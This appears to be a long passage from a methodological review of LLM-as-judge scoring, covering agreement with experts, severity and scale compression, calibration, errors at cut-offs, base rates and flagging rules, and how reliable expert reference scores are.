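Disagreement among the reviewers explains much of their low agreement with the models. Their ICCs with one another ranged from 0.15 to 0.55 and were lowest on the subjective criteria. Many scored abstracts outside their own field, and each scored between 1 and 28 abstracts, so differences in personal strictness added noise. Even a model that judged impact perfectly would have matched these scores poorly. Gemini's 0.04 is harder to explain this way, since the other two models did better against the same reviewers.

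More recent models may already agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another, even on criteria that need judgement. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six dimensions, including novelty and importance. The average correlation was 0.57 between experts and 0.59 between GPT-6 Astra and the experts. Soundness was the hardest dimension for both the experts and Astra, and the only one on which Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another. Judging whether a research plan would work takes knowledge that the plan may not contain.

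### Lenient on ideas, severe on spelling

A model can match an expert's average score and still apply individual criteria differently. Researchers often look for this with Rasch analysis, which estimates the quality of each item, the strictness of each rater and the difficulty of each criterion from the same set of scores. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, use this version:

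log[P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

P(c) is the probability that an item receives score c. θ is the item's quality, ρ the rater's severity, δ the difficulty of getting a high score on the criterion, and τ_c the difficulty of moving up from score c to c + 1. If one rater's ρ is 1 higher than another's, that rater's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores are e⁻¹, or about 0.37, times the other's. An extra term for each pairing of rater and criterion shows whether a rater is strict on some criteria and generous on others.

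*Judging the Judges* applied Rasch analysis to an English writing assessment. The model was about as severe overall as the human expert, and their scores agreed well, but the model was relatively lenient on the development of ideas and more severe on language conventions. Llama was similarly harsh on grammar and conventions in the large essay study. Models and experts can therefore disagree even on features that a reader can check line by line, such as spelling and punctuation. Perhaps the models penalise slips that teachers forgive because the meaning is still clear.

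When scoring news summaries, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 differed most from experts on fluency, which covers only whether the sentences are well formed. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, compared each model's scores with the median of three experts' scores on 320 summaries. Alpha on fluency was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen, compared with between 0.48 and 0.64 on coherence, relevance and consistency with the source article.

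The rubric probably contributed to the disagreement on fluency. It called for text without formatting problems, but every summary in the collection is in lower case. The models may have deducted points for missing capitals while the experts ignored them. Haldar and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the experts' fluency scores from the models' internal activity, and these reached alphas of 0.56 and 0.60. Both models therefore contained useful information about fluency, though some of the improvement must come from the training, which taught the classifiers how the experts used the scale.

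Cong and colleagues used the same collection of summaries with 17 smaller models. They called a set of ratings "hard" if it differed by more than the median amount from the Rasch prediction, which allows for quality, severity and difficulty. On consistency with the source, 75% of the models' sets were hard, compared with 51% of the humans'. On coherence, 35% of the models' sets and 57% of the humans' were hard. Consistency is a factual criterion, but judging it requires comparing each claim with the article, which may be difficult for models with at most 14 billion parameters. Coherence depends more on taste, and the human raters varied more on it.

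The criterion with the biggest difference can also depend on how the difference is measured. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), a patent attorney and a model scored the same draft patents. For the strength of the legal claims, the correlation between their scores was only 0.10, but the model's average was within 0.06 points of the attorney's. For the quality of the figures, the model ranked the drafts much as the attorney did but gave higher scores. Subtracting a constant could correct the scores for figures, but it wouldn't help with claim strength, where the model and the attorney disagreed about which drafts were better.

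### The missing "strongly agree"

Models and experts can also use the points of a scale differently. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) asked 15 models to respond to 885 economic propositions that panels of leading economists had already answered. The table leaves out the economists' abstentions, which were 17.9% of their responses.

| Answer | Economists | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 16.0% | 0.1% |
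| Agree | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.8% | 2.7% |

The models almost never chose "strongly agree", but they chose "strongly disagree" nearly as often as the economists did. They were also less likely than the economists to choose "uncertain", so they were not simply favoring the middle of the scale. Gürdal and Torul suspect that training models to sound neutral suppresses strong answers, but that would not explain why the models avoided "strongly agree" and not "strongly disagree".

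Part of the gap comes from comparing models with individual economists. A panel's most common answer is usually milder than the answers of its most confident members, so a model that always gave the most common answer would use "strongly agree" less often than individual economists do. Such a model would probably still use "strongly agree" far more often than once in a thousand answers.

Gürdal and Torul also measured how similar the models' written reasons were to reference statements for each answer. This method assigned 22% of the weight to "strongly agree", which they interpret as conviction not visible in the votes. I would be cautious about that interpretation.

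The similarity measure matched the economists' most common answer much less often than the plain votes did. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, the match rate was 38% with the measure and 65% with the votes. The extra weight at the ends of the scale may therefore come from the similarity measure.

Most of the models' errors were small. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the economists' most common answer 59% of the time and was within one step of it 97% of the time. Errors were larger when the economists were divided, by about 0.43 points for each one-point increase in the standard deviation of their votes. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because the most common answer represents a divided panel poorly.

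### What happens when a model avoids the ends of a scale?

Suppose a model copied the economists' answers exactly, except that it changed every "strongly agree" to "agree". Given the distribution of economists' answers in the table, exact agreement would be 84%, kappa 0.77 and quadratic weighted kappa 0.91. Weighted kappa is high even though the model never uses the top category, because every error is only one step on the scale.

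The effect on totals is larger for the best items. On ten criteria scored from 1 to 5, a model that gives a 4 wherever a 5 is deserved would give 40 points instead of 50 to an item that deserves a 5 on everything. An item that deserves a 4 on everything would also get 4 on each criterion, so no later adjustment of the model's scores could separate the two.

A model can also shrink its scores towards the middle from both ends. If h is the expert's score and c is the share of the spread that remains, the model's score is:

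m = 3 + c(h − 3)

With c at 0.5, expert totals of 50, 30 and 10 become 40, 30 and 20. The correlation is perfect, but if the experts' average is 3, the quadratic weighted kappa is 2c/(1 + c²), or 0.80. Adding criteria does not help, because strong items score too low on every criterion and weak items too high, so the errors don't cancel. The items stay in the same order, so stretching the scores back out would correct them. Either pattern can move items across a cut-off near the end of the scale.

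Gemini showed a mild version of this in the medical education study. Its total scores had a standard deviation of 1.75, compared with 2.00 for the humans, and its scoring was most lenient for the weakest articles. GPT-5 and Claude each had a standard deviation of 2.02 and showed no such trend.

Shrinkage is easy to overestimate. On Brazilian essays scored from 0 to 1,000, Sunkavalli found that models averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. But the essays with the highest human scores include many that a marker happened to score too generously, so even an unbiased model would tend to score them lower. To avoid this problem, Sunkavalli took four sets of English essays, each essay scored by two people, sorted them by one rater's score and compared the models' scores with the other rater's.

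All 11 models clearly showed the shrinkage in two sets. It was absent in the third set and reversed in the fourth, which consisted of long narratives. A project should check for it on its own items before stretching any scores.

### What better instructions have improved

Scoring each criterion in a separate prompt has the most direct evidence, since it halved the halo effect in Sunkavalli's study. A smaller halo effect makes a writer's particular strengths and weaknesses easier to see, but it does not show that each score moved closer to the teachers'.

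Putting several items in one prompt can also improve agreement. Liu and colleagues found that models gave lower average scores and agreed better with the reviewers when they graded ten abstracts at a time instead of one. The other abstracts may help a model judge what is typical. An abstract's position in the batch made no significant difference, and reshuffling the batches changed average scores only slightly.

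When criteria are narrow yes-or-no questions, models can agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, though some disagreement remains. In *PRBench* (2025), models and experts marked each expert-written criterion as present or absent in answers to professional questions. Two of the three models had an average kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, compared with 0.59 between experts.

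The effect of more detailed wording is less predictable. In the essay study, the full rubric improved Llama's agreement on overall scores but usually lowered it on separate criteria. Sunkavalli found that paraphrasing the rubric changed the models' order of strictness considerably in English but much less in Portuguese. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones also changed how strictly models scored, by as much as 0.8 standard deviations of the human scores for one model. A new definition therefore needs testing against expert scores, even if it seems clear to its author.

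There is less evidence for scored examples. Aldalou and colleagues suggest adding examples and counterexamples for the domains with low agreement, and using a separate prompt for validity evidence, but have not yet tested either. Both seem worth trying on validity evidence, where the models' errors were large and mostly in one direction.

Impact, applicability and soundness are harder to fix in this way. If a conference replaced "Is this work important?" with "Does the abstract name a group that would use the result?", models and reviewers would probably agree more often. But the abstract of an unimportant paper can also name such a group, so the higher agreement would partly come from asking an easier question.

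## How do small scoring differences change decisions at a cut-off?

A small scoring error changes a decision only if the item lies near the cut-off. Suppose a safety policy needs 50 points to pass and a model scores every policy 2 points too high. A policy that the assessor scored 49 passes, while one scored 30 still fails. The number of wrong decisions depends on both the size of the error and how many items are close to the cut-off.

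If a model scores each of 1,000 policies 2 points higher than an assessor does, its effect on decisions depends on where the cut-off lies. When the assessor's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the model wrongly passes about 79 policies at a cut-off of 50, which increases the number that pass by 16%. At a cut-off of 70, it wrongly passes only about 13, but the assessor passes just 23, so the number that pass rises by more than half. A class at the far end of a scale, such as red in the Global Risk Index, can therefore change a lot in size when only a few items move.

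For errors that are small compared with the spread of scores, there is a simple approximation:

Wrong decisions ≈ items per point near the cut-off × MAE

The example has about 40 policies per point around 50, so a mean absolute error (MAE) of 2 points produces about 80 wrong decisions, whether the model is always too generous or errs equally in both directions. In the second case, the wrong passes and wrong fails cancel in the total, so the pass rate looks right.

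*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) provides data for checking the approximation. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers, each on a checklist of ten points. It got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong, nearly always by giving credit for a missing point, so its totals were about half a point too high on average. The correct totals averaged 5.5, with a standard deviation of 2.2. The last column applies the approximation to a bell curve with that average and standard deviation.

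| Pass mark | Wrong pass-or-fail decisions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | 6% |
| 5 | 7.2% | 8% |
| 6 | 10.0% | 9% |
| 7 | 8.3% | 8% |

The model was right on 95% of the checklist points, but at a pass mark of 6 it made the wrong pass/fail decision on 10% of answers. These errors were most common at that mark because many answers had totals of 5 or 6, where a one-point difference can change the decision. Accuracy measured at one pass mark is a poor predictor of accuracy at another.

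Small differences between human markers can also change how many students pass. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), three instructors marked the same university exam with an ICC of 0.95 on single questions. Their average grades were between 5.3 and 5.5 out of 10, and the pass mark was 5. One instructor failed 39.1% of the students and another failed 44.8%. These percentages fit a class of 87, so the difference would be five students. Four models using the instructors' rubric failed between 37.9% and 48.3%, or 33 to 42 students in a class of that size. The average grades of the strictest and most generous of these models differed by only 0.4 points.

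### Ninety videos about immunotherapy

Much larger differences appeared in a study of health information. In *General-purpose and medically adapted large language models versus oncologist consensus*, Yaslikaya, Ataş İpek and Erdem Palaz (2026) had three oncologists and four models score the transcripts of 90 YouTube videos about cancer immunotherapy. One of the models was MedGemma, which Google adapted for medicine. Each model scored every transcript three times, and the researchers averaged the results.

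The main instrument was DISCERN, a set of 16 questions about the reliability of treatment information, with totals from 16 to 80. The others were a global quality score from 1 to 5 and two percentage scores, for how understandable the material is and whether it tells patients what to do. The cut-offs were 51 on DISCERN, 4 on global quality and 70% on each of the other two. The researchers did not tell the experts or the models what the cut-offs were. A transcript counted as adequate if it reached at least three of the four cut-offs, or all four under a stricter rule. By the oncologists' majority vote, 35 transcripts were adequate under the first rule and 24 under the stricter one.

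| Rater | Average DISCERN score | Adequate transcripts failed, three of four | Inadequate transcripts passed, three of four | Inadequate transcripts passed, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 51.6 | – | – | – |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 50.7 | 2 of 35 | 6 of 55 | 3 of 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7 | 9 of 35 | 7 of 55 | 2 of 66 |
| MedGemma 27B | 62.5 | 3 of 35 | 26 of 55 | 8 of 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.6 | 3 of 35 | 43 of 55 | 14 of 66 |

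The DISCERN cut-off lies almost exactly at the experts' average, where transcripts are most plentiful, so an error of 11 to 13 points moves many of them across it. The experts scored half the transcripts at or above the cut-off. If the models' scores follow a bell curve, MedGemma and Gemini each put about nine in ten above it. A patient who watches a wrongly passed video might never hear which symptoms call for a doctor.

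A model can also pass too many items because its scores vary too little. When scoring whether a video tells patients what to do, MedGemma averaged 80%, only 7 points above the experts. But its scores had a standard deviation of 7 points, compared with the experts' 18, so nearly all of them were above the 70% cut-off. Of the 40 transcripts the experts judged inadequate on this measure, MedGemma passed 36 and Gemini passed all 40.

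An accurate average does not guarantee accurate decisions. Claude and ChatGPT had the same average DISCERN score, and Claude passed 33 transcripts, close to the experts' 35. But Claude made 16 wrong decisions, compared with ChatGPT's eight. Its total was still close to the experts' because its wrong passes and wrong fails nearly cancelled out.

The stricter rule reduced Gemini's wrong passes from 43 to 14 without changing its scores, probably because a transcript now had to reach the cut-off for understandability to pass. Understandability was the only measure on which Gemini's average was below the cut-off. Yaslikaya and colleagues also tried 180 combinations of cut-offs and rules. ChatGPT had the highest kappa in 178 of them, but its kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.92, so the level of agreement depended heavily on where the researchers set the cut-offs.

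Even rounding affected which videos passed. If a model's three runs give a video 4, 4 and 3 for global quality, the average is 3.67, which passes only if rounded to 4. When the researchers repeated the analysis without rounding, no model's average error on any instrument changed by more than 0.14 points. But under the stricter rule, Claude's kappa fell from 0.73 to 0.66, and Claude dropped from second place to last.

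The results apply to one prompt, which gave the models the scoring rules but not the full wording of the instruments. Gemini and MedGemma might have given lower scores with a fuller prompt.

### What calibration leaves behind

Subtracting 13 points from Gemini's DISCERN scores would remove the average bias but not the scatter around it. *Evaluating the Reliability and Agreement of Rubric-Guided LLM Scoring Versus Human Grading* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026) tested how far such a correction, called calibration, can go. Two instructors and a ChatGPT model scored 930 written answers from university courses in prompt engineering, Photoshop and AI video. Each answer received 0 to 3 points on each of five criteria, for a maximum of 15.

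The model was too generous in one course and too strict in the other two, so the researchers fitted a separate straight line for each:

Corrected score = a + b × model score

They chose a and b to fit the average of the two instructors' scores on 70% of the answers, then tested the correction on the other 30%.

| Measure on the test answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of agreement | −4.3 to +4.2 | −3.2 to +3.3 |
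| Mean absolute error | 1.62 | 1.22 |
| Same side of a 9-point cut-off, all answers | 88% | 90% |
| Same side, answers within 1.5 points of 9 | 81% | 81% |
| Same side of a 12-point cut-off, all answers | 68% | 76% |
| Same side, answers within 1.5 points of 12 | 61% | 69% |

Most of the improvement came from the slope, b. The model had scored weak answers too low and strong ones too high, so adding or subtracting a constant reduced the error only slightly, to 1.59 points.

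Calibration could do little more near the cut-offs because the remaining errors were mostly scatter. The corrected limits imply that the differences had a standard deviation of about 1.65 points. If these differences followed a bell curve and the answers were spread evenly within 1.5 points of a cut-off, about a third of those answers would fall on the wrong side. The actual share was 31% at the 12-point cut-off and 19% at the 9-point one.

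Agreement at the 12-point cut-off was only 7 points higher for all answers than for those near it, which suggests that most answers were near it. A cut-off with fewer scores near it would have caused fewer errors, but a university can rarely choose its grade boundaries that way. Kim and colleagues recommend that people decide the borderline cases.

The two instructors would also have disagreed about many of these answers. Their limits of agreement with each other were −3.9 to +2.6, about as wide as the corrected model's limits with their average. Comparing the model with an average rather than a single instructor favours it somewhat.

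Calibration seems to have worked better in *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025), where the models marked more strictly than the human grader. After the researchers adjusted the grade boundaries for this, students would generally have received the same letter grades from the models as from the human. Each student's grade was an average over four homework assignments, and averaging reduces the scatter that calibration cannot remove.

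### When red items are rare

Suppose 50 of 1,000 tools are truly red, and a model flags 90% of them and clears 95% of the rest. It correctly flags 45 tools and wrongly flags about 48 (5% of 950), so more than half of its flags are wrong, although it classifies almost 95% of all the tools correctly.

The share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate p, the share of red items that the model catches S, and the share of other items that it wrongly flags F:

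Correct share = pS / [pS + (1 − p)F]

The table applies the same model to sets with different base rates.

| Truly red, of 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 230 | 207 | 39 | 84% |
| 50 | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |

A project that tests its model on a balanced set of red and harmless tools will get results like those in the first row, but in actual use it may get results like those in the third or fourth. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) measured how well models detect made-up references in scientific papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the false references and wrongly flagged 16% of the real ones. On a test set where more than half the references were false, 87% of its flags were correct. If 2% of references were false, which the researchers consider realistic, only about 10%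 of its flags would be correct.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more cautious, catching 48% of the false references and flagging 5% of the real ones. Among 1,000 references with 20 false ones, it would find about 10 and raise 49 false alarms, while Sonnet would find 18 and raise 158. *HALLMARK* emphasises false alarms because people must check every flag before accusing an author. In a search for dangerous tools, misses are a bigger concern than false alarms. In the example of 1,000 tools, experts would need to review only 93, a large saving even if half the flags are wrong, but the model missed five red tools.

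For very rare classes, even an excellent model produces many wrong flags. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses language models to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. If one item in 1,000 breaks a rule and an otherwise accurate model wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000, about half its flags will be wrong. The team therefore adjusts its prompts mainly to reduce false flags, while requiring a minimum detection rate. Specialists who review the wrongly flagged items typically find borderline material rather than plainly harmless posts. So many false flags in a rare class are errors near a cut-off, and they outnumber the correct flags because far more items fall just below the cut-off than above it.

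A small pilot set reveals almost nothing about a model's detection rate or false-flag rate. With a base rate of 5%, a random pilot of 20 tools contains one red tool on average, and 36% of such pilots contain none. If the pilot contains exactly one, the measured detection rate can only be 0% or 100%. A model that clears all 19 harmless tools could still have a false-flag rate of almost 15%, which would mean about 140 wrong flags in the full set.

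A random sample would need about 600 tools to include 30 red ones, and catching 27 of those would still leave a 95% interval of 74% to 97% for the detection rate. Adding known red tools to the pilot takes less effort and can measure detection, as long as the added tools are no easier to recognise than those in a random sample. The project must still estimate false flags from ordinary tools.

### Flagging an item on any one criterion

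Screening projects often flag an item if it passes the cut-off on any criterion, so that low scores on other criteria cannot hide a serious danger on one. Medical researchers call this rule "believe the positive", according to *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*. The rule catches more of the dangerous items, but each added criterion also makes it more likely to flag a harmless one.

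With 17 criteria, a false-flag rate of 2% on each, and independent errors, the share of harmless items with at least one false flag is:

1 − 0.98¹⁷ = 29%

Among 950 harmless tools, the rule would wrongly flag about 276. Even if it caught all 50 red tools, only 15% of its flags would be correct. To keep the overall false-flag rate at 5%, the model would need a rate of about 0.3% on each criterion.

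This rule depends on the highest score rather than the average, and the highest score is often the one with the largest upward error. If the errors on 17 criteria are independent and each has a standard deviation of half a point, the largest upward error is typically about 0.9 points. Requiring two criteria to pass the cut-off would lower the false-flag rate from 29% to 4.5%, but it would miss any tool that is dangerous in only one way.

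Errors on different criteria are rarely independent. The overall rate stays at 2% if the same harmless items trigger every false flag, and rises to 34% if no item triggers more than one. The rates also differ between criteria. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), which tests how well models check the quality of engineering requirements, reports a median false-flag rate of 67% for one criterion and zero for two others. A single criterion with a 67% rate would make the whole rule useless, however good the others were.

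The problem also occurs in commercial systems. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 automated evaluators at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. Each evaluator uses a language model to look for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or excessive praise. At least one evaluator flagged 2,086 of the 2,482 test cases, or 84%. The evaluators raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct.

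The team chose a suitable model for each evaluator and rewrote many of the instructions to require clear failures. Often, it also had the model judge a response several times and flag it only if every run failed it. For 11 evaluators, the team removed a version of the any-criterion rule from the instructions, under which failing one line of a checklist failed the whole response. The number of flagged cases fell to 72, with 88 flags in total, 43 of them correct. The system therefore found more real failures than before with far fewer flags.

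Repeating the judgement could remove only random errors. One evaluator, which looked for incomplete answers, flagged a response only after failing it five times in a row, yet all 20 of its remaining flags were wrong. The revised evaluators caught all 570 severe failures that the team had written as a test. This suggests that they catch obvious failures, but not that they catch subtle ones, because the team had removed borderline cases from the test.

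### A screening of 1,000 preprints

*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used an any-criterion rule to look for biology papers that might contain information open to misuse. The researchers began with 52,713 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. A keyword search reduced these to 2,361, and the 1,000 most recent went to GPT-4.1, which read their titles and abstracts and rated each paper from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. It did this three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The researchers averaged the three runs and flagged a paper if its average on any criterion was 3 or more.

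The rule flagged 232 papers, or 23.2%. This share applies only to papers that had already matched the keywords. If the same share held for all 2,361 matching papers, the flagged papers would be about 1% of the original collection.

The earlier arithmetic shows that the 23.2% is weak evidence of how many papers deserved a flag. If errors are independent, a false-flag rate of 1.5% on each criterion would produce that figure even if no paper deserved a flag. The 232 flags could also be 50 correct and 182 wrong, or 200 correct and 32 wrong. If the model caught every paper that deserved a flag, the false-flag rate per criterion would be about 1.2% in the first case and 0.2% in the second. Only a large comparison with expert scores could tell such low rates apart, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they have not done one.

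The errors were probably not independent. The criteria belong to three groups, and the two groups with the most flagged papers had 56 of those papers in common, compared with about 16 expected if the flags were unrelated. Some overlap is expected, because a paper that truly raises one concern may well raise another. But a single misleading phrase could also increase several scores.

The model's scores were not very stable either. Krippendorff's alpha between its three runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across the 17 criteria and was below 0.67 on nine of them. Averaging the runs helps, but a paper that gets a flag with scores of 3, 3 and 3 would lose it if one score dropped to 2. Under a rule that flags a paper on any single criterion, a one-point change on even the least consistent criterion can decide the outcome.

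The choice of model probably mattered more. The openly available gpt-oss-120b gave the keyword-matched papers an average score of 0.19 across the criteria, compared with 1.16 for GPT-4.1. With the same cut-off of 3, gpt-oss-120b would almost certainly have flagged far fewer papers. Without expert scores, we can't tell whether GPT-4.1 was too strict or gpt-oss-120b too lenient.

The researchers checked the scoring on 500 biology preprints that had not matched the keywords and 500 papers from a server used mainly for other sciences. Average scores were near zero in both groups, so the scoring clearly separates relevant papers from irrelevant ones. But a cut-off of 3 has to separate worrying papers from harmless ones on similar subjects, which is much harder. For now, the 232 papers are best treated as a list for experts to review, not as an estimate of how many preprints are dangerous.

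## Can the experts' scores be trusted as the standard of comparison?

Expert scores for the biology preprints would help show whether GPT-4.1 flagged too many of them, but experts can miss things, and two careful readers can understand the same criterion differently. Most studies of agreement still treat the expert's score as correct and count every difference as the model's error.

Li, Zirikly and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes*, found an unclear criterion while preparing GPT-4o to rate patients' depression from 1 to 7. Some psychiatrists' notes described people who had been depressed for weeks but were now improving. With the original wording, even a stronger model could have based its rating on either the earlier weeks or the patient's current state. The scale covers severity at the time of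 the visit, so the researchers told the model to give priority to the current state.

Whether language models score higher or lower than experts doesn't show which of them is wrong. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), language models scored one another's assessments of merchant risk an average of 0.46 points higher than the consensus of 26 payment-industry experts. The paper treats the experts' scores as the realistic ones, which is reasonable with 26 experts. But many projects have only one assessor per item, and in an exam for medical students, that assessor turned out to be more lenient than the model.

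### Who was right about 882 disputed scores?

In a history-taking exam, a student questions an actor playing a patient while an examiner in the room fills in a checklist. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transcript-based large language model scoring as a low-cost second rater*, had a DeepSeek model score the same checklists from 240 transcripts of one such exam. The examiner and the model worked independently and agreed on 7,523 of 8,405 checklist scores (89.5%), differing on 882.

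Three experts then re-scored the 882 without seeing either original score. At least two of the three agreed on 818 of them.

| Majority of the three experts | Scores | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | about 536 | 65.5% |
| Agreed with the examiner | about 228 | 27.9% |
| Agreed with neither | about 54 | 6.6% |

A study that used the examiner as its standard would have counted all 882 disagreements as the model's errors. Where the panel awarded no points, the model had also awarded none 69% of the time, while the examiner had done so only 26% of the time. Examiners who score live can get tired, or a good general impression can lead them to give credit for a question the student never asked.

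The panel is an imperfect standard. Its Fleiss kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was only 0.45. Some disagreement is expected, since these were the hardest scores in the exam, as two raters had already differed on them. The model also stayed ahead when Feng and colleagues counted only unanimous panel scores, or used a single expert's scores instead.

A more serious problem is that the panel and the model both relied on transcripts, while the examiner had watched the conversation. If a transcript left out a gesture or garbled a word, the panel and the model could make the same mistake and agree with each other against an examiner who was right. The 65.5% may therefore overstate the model's accuracy. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a standard independent of the transcripts to show that the model can replace a second human rater.

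Re-scoring only the disagreements also introduces a bias, because every agreed score counts as correct and the model's measured accuracy can only rise. Here it would rise from 89.5% to 96.6%. To guard against this, the experts also re-scored a sample of 752 agreed scores and confirmed 99.1% of them, which leaves about seven that the model and the examiner both got wrong. The 95% interval for the rate of these shared errors is 0.4% to 1.9%, so the full set of agreed scores probably contains between 30 and 140 of them. If the middle estimate of 68 is correct, the model was right on about 96% of all scores and the examiner on about 92%.

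The model and the examiner made errors on the same scores more often than would be expected by chance. By the same estimates, the model was wrong on about 350 scores and the examiner on about 660. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only about 28 scores. The actual number is probably around 120, including the 54 on which the panel rejected both. Some scores are hard to get right, and a question that was only partly asked can mislead both the model and the examiner.

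The method saves a great deal of work, because experts had to review only about a tenth of the scores. It suits an exam well, where a few shared errors rarely change a grade. Shared errors matter more in a search for dangerous software tools. If a model and an assessor both clear a tool that should be rated red, the panel won't review it because their scores agree, so a random check of agreed scores is essential in such a search.

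### Three psychiatrists and three standards

When several experts score every item, researchers still have to combine the scores into one standard. In the depression study, three psychiatrists independently rated 77 notes. Li and colleagues compared the models' scores with three different summaries of those ratings, using weighted kappa to measure agreement.

| Standard | Notes covered | GPT-4o | Llama 4 |
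|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three ratings | 77 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Score given by at least two psychiatrists | 68 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Score given by all three | 22 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

GPT-4o gave each note the same score throughout. Its kappa is highest, at 0.88, on the notes that the experts scored unanimously. Those notes are probably the easiest, so this kappa is a poor guide to how well GPT-4o agrees with the experts on the other 55.

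Agreement was lower with the majority scores than with the averages, which is more surprising because the majority scores leave out the nine notes on which all three psychiatrists differed. Rounding may be part of the reason. Ratings of 3, 3 and 4 have a majority score of 3 and an average of 3.33. The researchers describe rounding averages up "as needed", and if they rounded 3.33 to 4, the standard was higher than the majority score. GPT-4o scored 22 notes above the rounded average and 9 below it, so a higher standard would have matched its scores more often.

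Averaging the psychiatrists' scores raises a model's apparent agreement with them, even without rounding, because much of each psychiatrist's personal error cancels out. The psychiatrists' agreement with one another, a kappa of 0.77 to 0.78, does not benefit from averaging because it compares pairs of individual ratings, which both still contain that error. Comparing the model's 0.85 with that 0.77 is therefore unfair to the psychiatrists.

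A fair comparison asks how well one more psychiatrist would agree with the average. If r is the agreement between two assessors and k is the number whose scores go into the average, the expected figure is roughly:

Agreement with the average = r × √{k / [1 + (k − 1)r]}

The formula is exact for correlations when all assessors are equally reliable, and a reasonable guide for weighted kappa. With r = 0.775 and k = 3, it gives 0.84. GPT-4o therefore did about as well as a fourth psychiatrist of similar skill would have. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and warn that comparing the model with an average may inflate its kappa.

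The extra psychiatrist has to be someone other than the original three. One of those three would reach about 0.92 against the group's average, but that figure would be inflated because the average includes her own rating.

### What an overall figure conceals

He, Shan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with real raters in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*. They reanalysed three published collections of ratings from software engineering. They measured each rater's agreement with the median score of the others, then compared the result with a language model's agreement with the panel's median.

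The table shows alphas for two of the collections. One has 400 commit messages, the short notes programmers write to describe a change to their code. Six people rated how well each message described what had changed and why. The other has 124 pieces of code that nine students rated for readability. The models in the table are the ones that did best in the original studies.

| Criterion | Humans with one another | One human with the others' median | Formula's estimate | Model with the median |
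|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why the code changed | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| What changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

On the first and third criteria, the model seems to beat the humans only when it is compared with a steadier target than they are. The formula comes close to the measured baselines, so readers can use it to make a rough correction when a study reports only how well its experts agreed with one another. Formal tests of whether an assessor can be replaced also need to compare the model and the humans with the same target.

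An overall alpha also conceals how unevenly people agree. He and colleagues split the commit messages by how far apart the six ratings were, on a scale from 0 to 4. These are the results for explaining why the code changed:

| Spread of the six ratings | Share of messages | Humans with one another | One human with the others' median | GPT-4 with the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 21% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
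| One point | 29% | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Two points or more | 50% | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

GPT-4's overall 0.75 is respectable, but the model fell clearly short on messages that people found easy and appeared to lead on messages they disputed. The shortfall matters more, because a model should be able to match a score that six people gave independently. The alpha of 0.58 on the easy messages may exaggerate the shortfall, though, since alpha drops when nearly all the scores are the same. The lead of 0.06 on disputed messages is small enough to be chance.

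Choosing items because people disagreed about them can by itself make another scorer look better than those people. Suppose researchers pick out the essays on which Ann and Ben gave different marks. Ann and Ben are bound to agree poorly on those essays. The researchers didn't use the marks of a third scorer, Carla, to choose the essays, so her marks will often fall between Ann's and Ben's, and she will seem to be the better judge.

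He and colleagues tested for this effect with 1,163 summaries of computer code, each rated by three people. Where all three differed on whether a summary covered the content, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with their median was above 0.4, while the humans' alpha with one another was near zero. The researchers then put one of the human raters in the model's place and used only the other two to pick the disputed summaries. The human's lead was 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, larger than GPT-4-turbo's leads of 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. A lead on disputed items is therefore very weak evidence that a model judges them better than people do.

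Newer models did not close the gap. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each beat the best model from the original studies in at most four of nine comparisons, though they used prompts written for the older models, which may have held them back. The raters were mostly students and volunteers, so a model that falls short of them doesn't necessarily fall short of an expert.

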